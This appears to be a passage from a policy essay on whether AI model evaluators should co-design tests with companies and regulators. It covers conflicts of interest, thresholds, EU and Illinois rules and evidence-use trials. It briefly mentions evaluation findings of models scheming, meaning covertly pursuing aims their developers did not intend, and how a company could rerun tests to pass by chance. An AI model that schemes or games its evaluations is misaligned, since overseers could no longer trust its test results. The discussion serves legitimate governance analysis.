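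The scheme also addresses Patton's argument about values. Legislators would decide which risks need evaluation, standards bodies would set the criteria, evaluators would run the tests, and regulators would decide what the findings mean for a model's release. A public authority could therefore decide how much danger to accept without joining evaluators in designing the tests. However, general criteria written long before a test may fit a particular decision badly. In the hospital example, evaluators could not have learned from such criteria which old software to install.

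Kalkar and colleagues are less confident about political and ideological conflicts. Disclosure and recusal can manage financial ones, but evaluators cannot easily declare a shared outlook and may not know they have one. The pool of qualified people is small and overlaps heavily with AI companies' staff. Kalkar and colleagues quote the Center for Democracy and Technology on the "cultural or social entanglement" between the two groups, who often share networks and ideas about AI risk. They say evaluators may hold views about AI as long as those views do not determine the findings in advance. They call for research on how to detect when that has happened, so this part of independence does not yet have a working rule.

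### Evaluators and policy advocates

In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, written when OpenAI's o1 was a current model, Leicht argues that evaluators' ties to policy advocates also make their results politically easy to dismiss. Many prominent evaluation organisations share funders with policy groups that want laws to require evaluations, so those groups are in effect campaigning for the evaluators' funding and jobs. Leicht's example is Dan Hendrycks, who helped draft SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill, and was also involved in Gray Swan, a for-profit evaluation company. Hendrycks eventually resolved the conflict, but Leicht thinks the bill had already lost political support because of it.

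Leicht expected opponents of AI regulation to start tracing such connections. Bak-Coleman, who regards claims that AI is about to destroy humanity as crankery, did something close to this in November 2026. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* examined the Forum's twelve member organisations and found recurring names and funders. One METR board member, Rajiv Dattani, had been a founding adviser at Transluce and also co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*. These connections don't show that anyone altered a finding, and it would take experiments and audit records to establish whether closeness does alter findings. But Leicht's argument doesn't depend on altered findings, because the connections alone can give a legislator who dislikes a result a reason to ignore it.

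Leicht also argues that developers gain from some alarming findings. A result suggesting that a model can scheme, or covertly pursue aims its developers did not intend, also suggests that the model is powerful. That helps a company like OpenAI, which says it is on track to build artificial general intelligence. Developers can encourage such findings by choosing which evaluators get access and which results to feature when they release a model. The press encourages them too. Leicht reckons that a model that misbehaves 1% of the time makes almost as good a headline as one that does so 50% of the time.

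In the earlier calculation, alarming results stayed credible because a company would rig a test only to pass it. If Leicht is right, a company may also like to look dangerous, and outsiders who suspect this have grounds to discount its failures as well as its passes. But the publicity is welcome only while the finding does the company no harm, and few companies would want a finding that delayed a launch.

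Leicht proposes a clearer division of labour. Evaluators would become ordinary businesses with fewer ties to the AI safety movement, and government institutes or civil society groups with no stake in the industry would hire them and direct their work. This supports only part of the case for independence, because it separates evaluators from advocates and companies but lets a public body tell them what to test. If AI companies were the customers instead, evaluators might go easy on them to win repeat business, a risk that Kalkar and colleagues describe.

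### The dispute over co-production in health research

In *The dark side of coproduction* (2019), a paper on health research, Oliver, Kothari and Mays argued that advocates of working with stakeholders rarely mention the drawbacks. They described five kinds. Collaboration can harm the research itself, for example when partners' interests shape its questions or conclusions. It makes the process slower and more expensive. It carries professional risks, such as losing a reputation for independence, and personal ones, such as stress and conflict. It can also damage the standing of scholarship more widely. Oliver and colleagues found little strong evidence that co-production delivers its promised benefits, so they advised researchers to be cautious and to be clear about what they expect it to achieve.

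Williams and colleagues objected in *Lost in the shadows* (2020), mainly because they thought Oliver and colleagues had defined co-production so broadly that it covered almost any collaboration. Williams and colleagues reserve the term for work that shares power with people who normally have little of it, such as patients and marginalised citizens. They thought the critics had taken legitimate worries about researchers working with practitioners and applied them to patients. They also said that Oliver and colleagues had neglected the democratic reasons for involving people, and had blamed co-production for bad practice that universities' incentives encourage.

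The reply is persuasive about patients, but it does little to defend the co-production of AI evaluations. A company that helps to design a test of its own model already has more money, information and lawyers than the evaluator. Williams and colleagues would presumably not call this co-production, but their objection does not answer the worries about powerful partners. The democratic argument, like Patton's argument from values, supports involving a regulator more than a company. It most strongly supports involving the hospitals and patients that an attack would harm, who seldom take part.

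The five costs of co-production do not all carry over equally to AI evaluation. Harm to the research gets worse with a powerful partner, because a company that dislikes a finding can withdraw the model or cancel the next contract, which a patient group cannot do. The risk to an evaluator's reputation grows for the same reason, and so does the risk to the field's, since a scandal at one evaluator would give people a reason to doubt the others. Design meetings take time that a large company can easily spare but a small evaluation team may need for testing. Personal strain probably shrinks the most, because company executives do not have to relive an illness in front of a committee, as patients sometimes do. But an evaluator who has to contradict a likely future employer may still find the work stressful.

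### What distance costs

An evaluator who keeps away from decision-makers may lack the access needed to run a good test. With poor access, evaluators can miss a dangerous ability, or exaggerate one because they do not know what the safeguards would stop. Auditors also need closer contact with a company to depend less on its word. In the four levels of assurance that Brundage and colleagues describe, auditors at the lower levels rely heavily on information from the company. At the highest level, they could rule out serious deception by the company, but only after seeing far more of its systems, records and staff. Nobody can yet carry out audits at the top two levels.

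Control over method is worth little without access to the necessary resources. Adan and colleagues studied twelve African AI evaluation projects and found that evaluators who controlled the design, but not the computers, data, funding and model access they relied on, never achieved more than partial independence. Official authority may not secure that access either. Kalkar and colleagues report that when Michigan's auditor general requested data about an algorithm used by the state's unemployment agency, the agency depended on an outside developer to supply the data and failed to provide it completely, credibly or on time. This impeded later audits.

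Kalkar and colleagues propose compelling access by law. The evaluator would state in a plan what it needed to see, an oversight body would check that the request was proportionate, and an arbitrator would settle disputes with binding rulings. If information was still missing, the evaluator could report insufficient evidence, so a company could not pass by withholding it. This would keep evaluators independent without leaving them uninformed, but many of the necessary institutions do not exist. California's new law on verification organisations sets out how to qualify as one but does not require any developer to hire one.

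Moving evaluators into the company does not guarantee a better test. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded work may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. Embedding does give evaluators a better chance of learning context, which is harder to compel than documents. A court can order a company to hand over its logs, but it cannot easily make an engineer mention that the evaluators are testing last month's filter. The engineer is probably more likely to tell evaluators who work nearby.

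## The case for sharing some choices and fixing the consequences in advance

A third position is based on the difference between informing an evaluation and controlling it. An engineer who tells evaluators that they are testing last month's filter, for example, improves the test without gaining control over the result. Decision-makers would help choose the question and the threshold, and would commit in advance to a response if a model reached that threshold. Evaluators alone would control the method, the test run and publication. Farmers and scientists in Nebraska divided their work in roughly this way, with the farmers proposing limits on pumping and the scientists modelling the aquifer.

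### Who should make each choice

The two sides should choose the question together because each knows things the other does not. A health agency knows which decision it faces and when, while evaluators may know of a danger that nobody at the agency has heard of. If only one side chooses, evaluators may test the wrong network, or decision-makers can leave out whatever might embarrass them. An agreement could let either side add questions but neither side remove any, and reserve part of the budget for the evaluators' own concerns. Companies seem to need prompting to look for previously unknown risks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the published safety policies of twelve AI companies, and most got close to zero for commitments to do so.

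Patton's argument from values implies that a regulator should help set the threshold. Officials can also easily disown a threshold that evaluators set alone. A company should have much less say, because a lenient threshold is less likely to block its launch.

Evaluators should choose the method, because a company or an agency that chose it could steer the result. Both have facts that evaluators need, so evaluators should ask for them and check them, for example by looking at several real hospitals instead of relying on the agency's description of a typical one. Decision-makers can also safely set minimum standards. The European Union's code for AI companies suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, which protects evaluators from being rushed and leaves them free to decide what to test.

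Evaluators also need sole control of the test run, because a company could otherwise repeat the test until it got a good result by chance. In the earlier example, a model that breaks into a network 40% of the time had about a one-in-six chance of passing by breaking in fewer than three times in ten attempts. A company that could run the test four times and submit the best result would pass about half the time.

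After the run, evaluators should decide what the result means, after hearing from people who know the setting. They should then decide what to publish, apart from details that would help an attacker or expose trade secrets. A company or government that made these choices could play down or withhold a bad result.

The final decision belongs to the decision-maker, who has the legal authority to make it and is accountable for it. Evaluators with the power to block a release would attract heavy lobbying, and they might design tests to get the outcome they wanted. Committing to a response in advance limits the decision-maker's options without giving the decision to the evaluators. An agency could still depart from the agreed response, but it would have to explain why in public.

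### Setting the threshold

A threshold combines a value judgement with a factual estimate, and these should come from different people. In an invented example, holding back a model until it has better safeguards would cost the public £20 million in lost benefits, and a serious attack on hospitals would cost £200 million. A regulator that weighs these costs equally should hold the model back if the chance of such an attack is above 10%. The evaluators estimate that this chance is 0.3 times the model's success rate in the test, so the threshold is a success rate of one in three.

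The regulator may legitimately decide that harm to patients deserves extra weight, which would lower the threshold. But the three-tenths figure is an empirical estimate, over which the regulator has no special authority. Evaluators should make that estimate and show how they reached it.

A company could do the same calculation honestly and reach a very different answer. Suppose the delay would cost it £20 million in profit, but it would pay only £50 million of the damage from an attack, with hospitals and patients bearing the rest. Even if the model broke in on every attempt, the company's expected loss would be £15 million, which is less than the £20 million cost of the delay, so it would not wait whatever the model's success rate.

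Where no regulator has power over the model, the company must make the commitment, because nobody else can keep it. Publishing the threshold before training begins would make it harder for the company to deliberately choose one that the model won't reach. This would only partly solve the problem, since companies can often predict roughly what their next model will do. Evaluators could also say publicly whether they think the threshold is too lenient, and the company could agree that any changes to it will apply only to later models.

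Some dangers are also much harder to express as a threshold than break-ins are. Leicht compares many evaluation results to the drawing that can be seen as a rabbit or a duck. When a model schemes after evaluators prompt it to, worried readers conclude that it can scheme, while sceptics think it just did what it was told. A threshold for scheming would have to specify which prompts count, and the two groups would probably disagree about that too. Leicht suggests paying more attention to how often models misbehave without such prompting.

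### Context, pressure and two international panels

Decision-makers can provide context for a result or put pressure on the people interpreting it, and may do both in the same meeting. Evaluators can check a health agency's claim that only 5% of hospitals still run the old software, but a ministry's warning that an alarming conclusion would frighten investors gives them no such fact to check. Evaluators could ask for comments in writing, change a finding only in response to evidence, and publish the comments alongside their replies. Officials could still apply pressure in a private phone call, but doing so would be riskier.

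Two international panels let governments take part in interpreting findings within fixed limits. One is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, which gives governments considerable power over wording. Scientists write a long report, and government delegates then approve its summary for policymakers line by line. The scientists can reject wording that conflicts with the full report.

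In Berlin in April 2014, government delegates went through the summary of a report on cutting emissions. Robert Stavins, an economist who helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, wrote in an open letter that they approved the summary's section on that subject only after removing almost three-quarters of the text. Delegates also cut figures comparing the emissions of countries grouped by income. The material stayed in the full report, which far fewer people read. Stavins accepted that the delegates were doing their job of protecting their countries' interests.

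The scientists could veto false sentences in the summary, but they could not stop governments from removing true ones. A company with line-by-line approval of an evaluation could likewise make it misleading just by deleting true statements. The benefit of the climate panel's process is that governments find it hard to disown a summary after approving every line.

The *International AI Safety Report*, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs, gives governments less control. For the first full edition, in January 2025, 30 countries, the EU, the United Nations and the OECD nominated members of an advisory panel. The panel commented on drafts, but the independent experts who wrote the report had full discretion over its content, so no government could delete an awkward finding. The report made no policy recommendations, and governments did not commit to acting on its findings.

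An AI evaluation could borrow from both. Evaluators would control the findings, as Bengio's writers did, while the regulator would approve a separate page stating what it will do for each possible result. The regulator would have to sign that page before the test, when it does not yet know the result.

### Whether consequences matter more than authorship

A stronger version of this position is that what has to happen after a test matters more than who designed it. In the earlier example with invented numbers, a binding rule might make decision-makers act on 90% of finished reports instead of 30%. If a wrong result does as much harm as a right one does good, the earlier formula shows the finished report's value rising from 0.27*B* to 0.81*B*, compared with 0.48*B* for co-production. If a wrong result does nine times as much harm, the finished report is worth 0.45*B* and the co-produced evaluation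 is still worth nothing.

But a binding rule also gives a company a much stronger reason to influence the test. In the example with the ninefold harm, an evaluation becomes worthless if its accuracy falls from 95% to 90%. Evaluators therefore need more independence when their results have automatic consequences, which is a good reason to combine advance commitments with evaluators' control of the method.

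Leicht argues that consequences also matter because people learn to ignore evaluations when alarming results repeatedly bring no response. Companies, Leicht notes, were increasingly releasing models alongside worrying results that had no visible effect on the release. Leicht thinks these results were only early signs of trouble in later models, which would make the dramatic coverage overblown. If the models really were seriously dangerous, evaluators should have called loudly for a halt. Opponents of regulation could later point out that evaluators had worried about o1 and nothing terrible had happened. Leicht suggests that wider use of evaluations might make things worse if nobody acts on them.

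Learning to ignore alarms in this way can be rational. Suppose an official thinks there is an even chance that alarming results indicate a real danger. If they do, each release has a 30% chance of causing visible harm within a year, and if they don't, it has none. After three harmless releases, the official should put the chance that the danger is real at only about one in four. But if the evaluators were warning about future models, those releases were no evidence against the warnings. Leicht therefore wants each evaluation to lead to a clear recommendation, ranging from "don't release this at all" to release without limits, and to specify whether the concern is the current model or a later one. A separate body could write the recommendation if evaluators thought it was beyond their role.

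The main reply is that a result can inform people's judgement without triggering a rule. Britain's cybersecurity agency issued a warning after two OpenAI models broke into AISI's most difficult test network, although AISI's report mentioned no threshold that required a warning. Officials who rely only on fixed triggers may also miss a danger that nobody set a trigger for, or feel obliged to act on a test that turns out to be flawed.

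This is a strong argument against making every response automatic, but it doesn't justify silence. A government could promise to publish a response within, say, 30 days of any alarming result, even if only to explain why it was doing nothing. That would address much of Leicht's worry about people getting used to inaction, though a government willing to give a bad explanation could still do nothing.

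### What existing rules require

When Leicht wrote, no jurisdiction required new models to achieve particular evaluation results before release. The European Union has since moved closer to that. Its AI Act imposes duties on companies whose models could cause large-scale harm. Companies can choose to meet those duties by following the EU's Code of Practice, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces. Those that sign must define measurable tiers of risk based on what their models can do, including at least one that the current model has not reached. They may develop, release or use a model only if they determine that its risks are acceptable. Otherwise they must add safeguards and assess it again.

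The company therefore has a binding commitment but largely sets its own threshold. It must justify its reasoning to the EU's AI Office before release and include a safety margin for problems such as weak elicitation. It must also keep a record of how and why it changes its safety framework.

Appendix 3.5 of the Code requires companies to have qualified independent evaluators test their models before release, in addition to their own testing. A company is exempt if the model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already gone through the process. It is also exempt if it searched for evaluators early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and failed to appoint anyone suitable. In that case, it must account for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

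The company appoints the evaluators, and the appendix's list of qualifications covers expertise, information security and confidentiality but not how they earn their money. The appendix does bar companies from storing or analysing evaluators' inputs or the model's answers during tests without permission. A separate provision covers outside evaluators who study a model after release. A company generally cannot delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days, except in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase the danger. Appendix 3.5 contains no such limit for tests before release.

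The AI Office has been able to enforce the underlying law since 2 August 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the European Commission can evaluate models itself, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The Commission can therefore overrule a company's judgement that a risk is acceptable, but it still has discretion over when to do so.

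Illinois's law, SB 315, specifies less about what should happen to a dangerous model. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and annual audits begin a year later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a version of the bill from before final passage, describes how the audits would work. Under that version, each large developer publishes a framework describing the thresholds it uses to identify catastrophic risks and how it responds to them, then hires an auditor to check whether it has complied. The developer may not make payment depend on the findings, and must publish the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. It may redact trade secrets and sensitive security information but must explain the redactions as far as it safely can.

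The auditors check compliance, so they need not test a model's capabilities themselves. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), the audits confirm that companies are following "their own standards". A company with a lenient threshold could therefore pass every year. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026) explains. The audit duty covers companies with revenue above $500 million, so a first penalty would be at most 0.2% of a company's annual revenue. Still, the law goes further than New York's, where the legislature passed a similar audit requirement, then dropped it after negotiations in which the industry had a lot of influence.

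The EU and Illinois both rely heavily on companies' own safety frameworks, so the wording of those frameworks matters. A good framework has an if-then structure. For example, if a model breaks into hospital networks in 30% of attempts, its filters must block 99% of such requests, and the company must pause if it cannot achieve that. Stelling and colleagues assessed the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied its rivals' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the newness of the field does not fully explain the low scores.

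The frameworks were especially weak on consequences. Most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and it was unclear who had the final say. Several measured risk relative to competitors, so standards could slip across the industry without any company breaking a promise. Some had become weaker over time with no clear justification. Stelling and colleagues assessed only the documents, which companies may have revised since December 2025. A company could act more responsibly than its framework requires, but an advance commitment is meant to keep outsiders from having to rely on that.

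Laws that punish companies for breaking their own frameworks could make this problem worse, because they give companies a reason to keep their commitments vague. California can already fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, though what counts as a violation is unclear. To avoid encouraging vague commitments, the law would need to set minimum thresholds or let a regulator reject weak ones.

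### Amodei's proposals for legislation

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed giving governments much more power over these decisions. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out five principles for American legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on AI systems improving themselves without human involvement, and control over the industry's overall pace. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or started using one internally. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would run mandatory tests, and all frontier companies would have to give embedded evaluators "roughly employee-like access".

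Most importantly, the government could block a model's release, and even its training or internal use, if it presented "an unacceptable risk to the public". Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process for this, to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. The proposal moves the final judgement from the company to a public authority, which is consistent with the argument about values. But "unacceptable" is not yet a threshold, and unless the government defined one before testing, officials could still bargain with a company over a bad result.

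To limit self-improvement, Amodei suggests a waiting period before a significantly more capable model can help develop later ones. A fixed wait doesn't depend on a test score, so a company cannot avoid it by arguing for an easier test. It would also give evaluators time to test the model. But it would delay a harmless model as long as a dangerous one, and it would achieve little if nobody could extend it when evaluators found a problem.

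Anthropic has adopted some of this voluntarily. It waits 14 days after training a model before letting it do research on improving future models, and it has delayed training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. It has also begun working with embedded evaluators, whose contracts determine how much they can see and publish. These steps make the proposals look practical. But a law along these lines would impose on rivals some burdens that Anthropic has already accepted, so legislators should not treat its advice as disinterested. Amodei says that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

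The proposals are only an outline for legislation. Democrats, who take control of Congress in January, say AI regulation will be a priority, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto anything they passed.

Even a law that passed might have little effect without enough evaluators to carry it out. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises another American proposal, under which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would test every frontier model before release. The centre could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline, so an understaffed agency would let models through before it had finished testing them. Amodei's plan would fix the inability to block a release, but the effect of a missed deadline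 would depend on whether the law then let the developer go ahead. If a model had to wait until the tests were finished, the company would have a reason to help evaluators finish quickly, but an understaffed agency could hold up safe models for months.

### Paying evaluators from a common fund

Evaluators who formally control the method may still hesitate to use that control if the company chooses and pays them. In 2025, Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie proposed a way around this in Tech Policy Press. Each leading company would contribute about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI to a fund, or roughly $10 million to $50 million at the time. They thought this was comparable to what large American companies pay for financial audits. An independent non-profit would run the fund, choose the evaluators and pay them. It would also move evaluators to a different company after a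 set period and give them a protected way to report interference.

The fund would remove an evaluator's fear of losing the next contract after a harsh report. Central payment was one part of a reform that made environmental auditors in Gujarat, India, report more truthfully. But evaluators as a group would still depend on the industry's money. Koivula and Tlaie want the companies' own Frontier Model Forum to convene the founding members and provide the initial funding, and they would let industry help write the rules on who qualifies. Companies that disliked the results could stop contributing or press for rules that favoured gentler evaluators. The compulsory fund that Kalkar and colleagues propose would stop companies from withdrawing their money, but they could still lobby over the rules.

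Evaluators paid by a fund would still need a legal right of access or the company's goodwill, because the fund cannot make a company open its systems to them. If evaluators rotate, a new team is less likely to go easy on the company than one that has worked with its staff for years, but it must first learn how the company's models, filters and staff work, and it may have little time to do so before the next release.

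## Does involving decision-makers make them use the findings?

Even supporters of separation mostly accept that decision-makers act more often on tests they helped design. The earlier calculations used invented figures, in which involvement doubles the rate of action from 30% to 60%. Real figures for AI evaluations do not seem to exist, so the best evidence comes from other fields where researchers want officials to use their work, mainly public health, city government and conservation.

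*What works to increase the use of evidence for policy decision-making* (Nduku, Stevenson and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 164 studies of programmes that try to get policymakers to use evidence. Only 18 of the studies estimated what would have happened without the programme, for example by running a randomised trial. Seven of those 18 measured whether policymakers used evidence, while the others measured intermediate steps, such as skills and beliefs. None of the 18 tested co-production, and none tested contact between researchers and policymakers separately from other kinds of help.

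This gap does not show that co-production fails, because the review found no trials that tested it. Nduku and colleagues think co-production is difficult to test in trials, though they cite randomised trials with officials in Brazil and Pakistan as proof that rigorous experiments on evidence use are possible. They included only studies in English and stopped searching in January 2023, so they could have missed a relevant trial.

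The gap does mean that confident claims about co-production go beyond the evidence. Nduku and colleagues write in their plain-language summary that "active stakeholder collaboration drives policy impact", but their 18 impact evaluations cannot establish this. The claim fits better with the other part of their review, 152 studies from low- and middle-income countries. Most of these are qualitative evaluations or practitioners' reflections, and they suggest that programmes work better when they start from what policymakers want to know. Participants may well be right about why a programme worked, but they could not observe what the same policymakers would have done without it.

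The gap exists even though there are many programmes to study. In *What works to promote research-policy engagement?*, Oliver, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) found 1,923 activities that bring research and policy together, run by 513 organisations, but could find evaluations of only about 6% of them.

### Trials of closer contact

The closest thing to a trial of involvement took place in the United States Congress in 2019. Crowley, Scott and colleagues (2021), in *Lawmakers' Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved*, randomly assigned 96 congressional offices to one of two kinds of help with policy on children and families. The project offered the control group publicly available research materials. In the other group, a trained go-between asked staff what their goals were and what evidence they needed. The project then matched each office with researchers in the right field, trained those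 researchers to work with Congress, and arranged meetings. Staff could ask for a factsheet, a briefing or comments on a draft bill.

About six months later, staff in the second group placed 7% more value on research as a way of understanding issues (conceptual use). They did not place more value on instrumental use, or on using research to defend a position. Crowley and colleagues also examined the bills that offices introduced, which do not rely on self-reports. In the six months after the programme began, 23% more offices in the programme than in the control group introduced a bill on children or families that contained language about research. The groups had not differed in this way during the previous six months.

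A lottery decided which offices got the programme, so the programme probably caused the difference. Offices received an assessment of their needs, a matched team and meetings together, so it is less clear which part had the effect. The measure was also generous, because it counted bills that referred to scientific evidence or called for new studies. A finished bill would have counted as a success if a staff member had added a convenient citation to it. Guillot-Wright and Oliver evaluated the programme as part of the trial, and in *Improving the Influence of Evidence* they want more evidence about how such relationships form and what they lead to.

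The trial also tested only a light form of involvement. Offices said what they needed to know, and researchers answered mostly by explaining existing findings from their field. Nobody in Congress helped choose a method or agreed beforehand to act on a particular result. The trial therefore supports asking decision-makers what they need, which evaluators can do while staying independent.

An earlier Canadian trial suggests that more contact is not always better. In *A randomized controlled trial evaluating the impact of knowledge translation and exchange*, Dobbins, Hanna and colleagues (2009) studied 108 public health departments that were planning how to promote healthy weight in children. A third had access to a website of research reviews. Another third had the website and seven weekly emails, each linking to a relevant review and a short summary. The final third had both and a knowledge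 broker, a specialist who worked one-to-one with officials to find evidence and apply it to local plans. One full-time broker served 30 departments, and a part-time French-speaking broker served the other six.

The main outcome was officials' rating, from one to seven, of how far research had informed a recent decision, and the three groups did not differ detectably. The second outcome was how many of 11 recommended policies and programmes each department was running. Departments that received the emails but had no broker gained about 1.7 more than those with only the website. Departments with a broker received the same emails but did no better than those with only the website. The email group may have started about one programme behind, so part of its gain could have been catching up.

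The broker did seem to help departments that placed little value on research. In departments that already valued it, Dobbins and colleagues saw "no benefit and possibly a decrease" in the number of programmes. Nduku and colleagues later described this as a negative effect, which is firmer than the original wording. Departments that valued research may have found the broker unnecessary, or the broker may have prompted them to reconsider recent decisions. That could be a good use of evidence even if they ran fewer programmes for a while. The trial measured programmes only once after the year of help ended, so it could not show whether any decrease was temporary.

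An agency with its own AI specialists might similarly gain more from a short, relevant report than from months of meetings, while an agency new to AI might need the meetings. The analogy is loose, though, because the brokers helped departments interpret finished reviews, and the departments had no say in how the reviews were done.

### Cities that helped design their own trials

American cities have come much closer to co-production. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2023) followed up 73 randomised trials that 30 cities ran with the Behavioural Insights Team, an organisation that applies behavioural science to public services. City staff and the team's scientists planned the tests together and jointly designed the letters, emails and other messages, for example to get people to pay their bills on time. They aimed to test only messages that the city could plausibly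 adopt, and they dealt with legal and political obstacles before starting, which made conditions very favourable for Patton's approach.

Cities went on to use a tested message after only 27% of the trials. The results made surprisingly little difference:

| Result of the trial | Share of trials after which the city adopted a tested message |
|---|---|
| The message had no benefit or did worse | 25% |
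| The message did better, but chance could explain the gain | 25% |
| The message did better by a statistically significant margin | 30% |

Adoption rose more clearly with the size of the benefit, from 17% in the bottom third of trials to 38% in the top third, but that difference could also be due to chance. Forgetfulness does not seem to explain the pattern, since city staff were correct in 14 of the 15 cases where they recalled a trial's results years later.

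The best predictor of adoption was whether the city had already been sending a similar message. Cities adopted the new version 67% of the time when a trial changed the wording of an existing message, but only 12% of the time when it introduced a new kind of message. DellaVigna and colleagues attribute this mainly to organisational inertia, because a city with an existing letter already has the staff and routine to send it. This is only a correlation, but it held when they compared trials within the same city and when they adjusted for many other differences. When they asked city employees what would most help them adopt successful messages, a leading answer was for decision-makers to make it a priority, while stronger evidence was among the least popular answers.

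Because all 73 trials were joint projects, the study cannot show how often cities would have acted on finished reports. Joint design helped a lot if that rate would have been 5%, but not at all if it would have been 27% anyway. The study shows that joint design is not enough to ensure that cities act on findings. It also suggests that an AI evaluation is more likely to affect a decision if it feeds into an existing process, such as a company's sign-off before release, than if someone must create a new procedure to respond to it.

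What officials learn by taking part may be lost when they leave. In the cities, adoption was 33% when at least one of the original staff still worked in the department and 19% when none did, although this gap too could be chance. Some cities also used what they had learned in other messages or ran more trials of their own, which looks like process use and is not counted in the 27% figure.

Finished reports can change decisions too. DellaVigna and colleagues describe an experiment by Hjort and colleagues in which Brazilian mayors learned about research on a successful reminder letter for taxpayers. The mayors became more likely to adopt such a letter, although they had played no part in designing the research. Briefs on agriculture and nutrition were less effective in an experiment that Nduku and colleagues reviewed. They helped readers with no prior view form accurate beliefs, but had little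 effect on readers with strong views. Receiving a brief mostly did not lead people to report using it. A fair test of co-production would compare it with the best finished reports, which are short, relevant to a decision and available before it is made.

### Correlations between contact and use

Policymakers and researchers usually mention contact when asked what helps evidence get used. *A systematic review of barriers to and facilitators of the use of evidence* (Oliver et al., 2014) covered 145 studies, and more than two-thirds reported that contact, collaboration or good relationships helped. But the review counted how often studies mentioned each factor and did not estimate how much difference it made. Most of the studies recorded people's perceptions, while only 14 used documentary proof and 11 used direct observation. People with academic affiliations wrote nearly all of them. Researchers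 whose work an agency ignored may find it easier to blame a lack of contact than a lack of quality, and officials may agree out of politeness.

Posner, McKenzie and Ricketts (2016) compared 15 cases in which researchers had used the same software tool to inform environmental planning, with different degrees of influence on policy. They surveyed decision-makers and had experts review the cases. According to the University of Vermont's *Why does some research lead to changes in public policy*, engagement with stakeholders predicted policy impact better than the work's perceived scientific credibility did. This fits the theory that credibility alone does not get research used, since consulting people can also make research seem more relevant and fair to them.

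The university presents consultation as the most effective way for environmental scholars to increase their influence, but the study cannot establish that. An agency that already intends to act on a project has more reason to answer emails and attend meetings, so the intention could have produced both the engagement and the impact. With only 15 cases, it is hard to separate the effect of engagement from the effect of prior intention. If engagement does affect decisions more than credibility does, there is also a risk that officials will rely on weak research by people they know.

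Researchers have also studied participation in evaluations specifically, and many expect it to be associated with greater use of the findings. Daigneault (2014), in *Taking stock of four decades of quantitative research on stakeholder participation*, mapped the quantitative studies of this idea and found that they made up a minority of the research. Because the study aimed to judge the strength of the evidence rather than combine the findings, it gives no average effect to compare with the cities' 27%.

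The question is hard to answer partly because researchers have lacked a good way to measure participation. *La participation à l'évaluation*, a thesis by Daigneault (2012), develops a scale that covers how extensively people take part, how diverse they are and how much control they have over the process. Control matters most for AI evaluations, and a study that only counted meetings would miss it.

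The most impressive numbers on co-production come from health research. *Identifying evidence of effectiveness in the co-creation of research* (Halvorsrud, Kucharska and colleagues, 2019) combined 26 studies, half of them randomised trials, in which patients or members of the public helped design or carry out research. It found small average gains in physical health and access to health services, and a moderate gain in community outcomes such as social support. The overall result for mental health was not statistically significant.

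These findings provide little evidence about whether officials use evaluations. The partners were patients and residents, not people with the power to approve a policy, and the outcomes were about health. The partners helped with the evaluation itself in only about 12% of the studies. Even the randomised trials may not isolate the effect of co-creation. A trial that compares a jointly designed exercise programme with no programme can show that the exercise works, but not that the joint design made it work better.

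### Measuring use

Most of the evidence depends on officials' own accounts of whether they used research, and the Canadian trial shows why that is a problem. Departments that had only the website rated their use of research 0.74 points higher on the seven-point scale at the end than at the start, but they were running no more of the recommended programmes. They may have used research in ways that the count missed, or they may just have learned which answer the researchers hoped to hear. Officials who have spent months helping to design an evaluation have even more reason to call it useful.

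A programme can also look more effective than it is when the outcome measures closely match its content. In Nduku and colleagues' review, the largest consistent gains in motivation and capability came from training junior ministers in Pakistan in quantitative research methods. The reviewers warn that this may be partly because the outcome measures closely matched what the course taught. Similarly, a regulator who helped to design a break-in test would probably do well on a quiz about it, but we would learn little from the score about how the regulator acted on the test's result.

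Researchers often measure decision-makers' opinions rather than their decisions. *Experimentation at the interface of science and policy*, a study of how policy experiments influence decision-makers, did this because so many things affect a decision that it is difficult to show what the evidence contributed. Public records avoid some of the problems with self-reports. In a proposal for a three-year trial of the congressional programme, Crowley planned to look for research in official statements and social media posts as well as bills. That would give researchers more to count, but politicians also cite research there to support decisions they have already made.

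Studies that use different measures are also hard to combine, so ten of them may provide little more evidence than one. *Measurement and outcomes of co-production in health and social care* (Nordin, Kjellstrom and colleagues, 2023) notes that the variety of measures makes the outcomes of co-production difficult to interpret.

A more basic problem is that decision-makers who volunteer to help may be the ones who would have used the findings anyway. Suppose 40 of 100 officials are keen on evidence and act on 70% of the results they receive, while the other 60 act on 20%. Taking part in the design doesn't change how often either group acts on results, but 80% of the keen officials volunteer, compared with 20% of the others. A researcher would then find that officials who took part acted on 56% of results and the rest acted on 27%, so involvement would appear to double use even though it had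 no effect.

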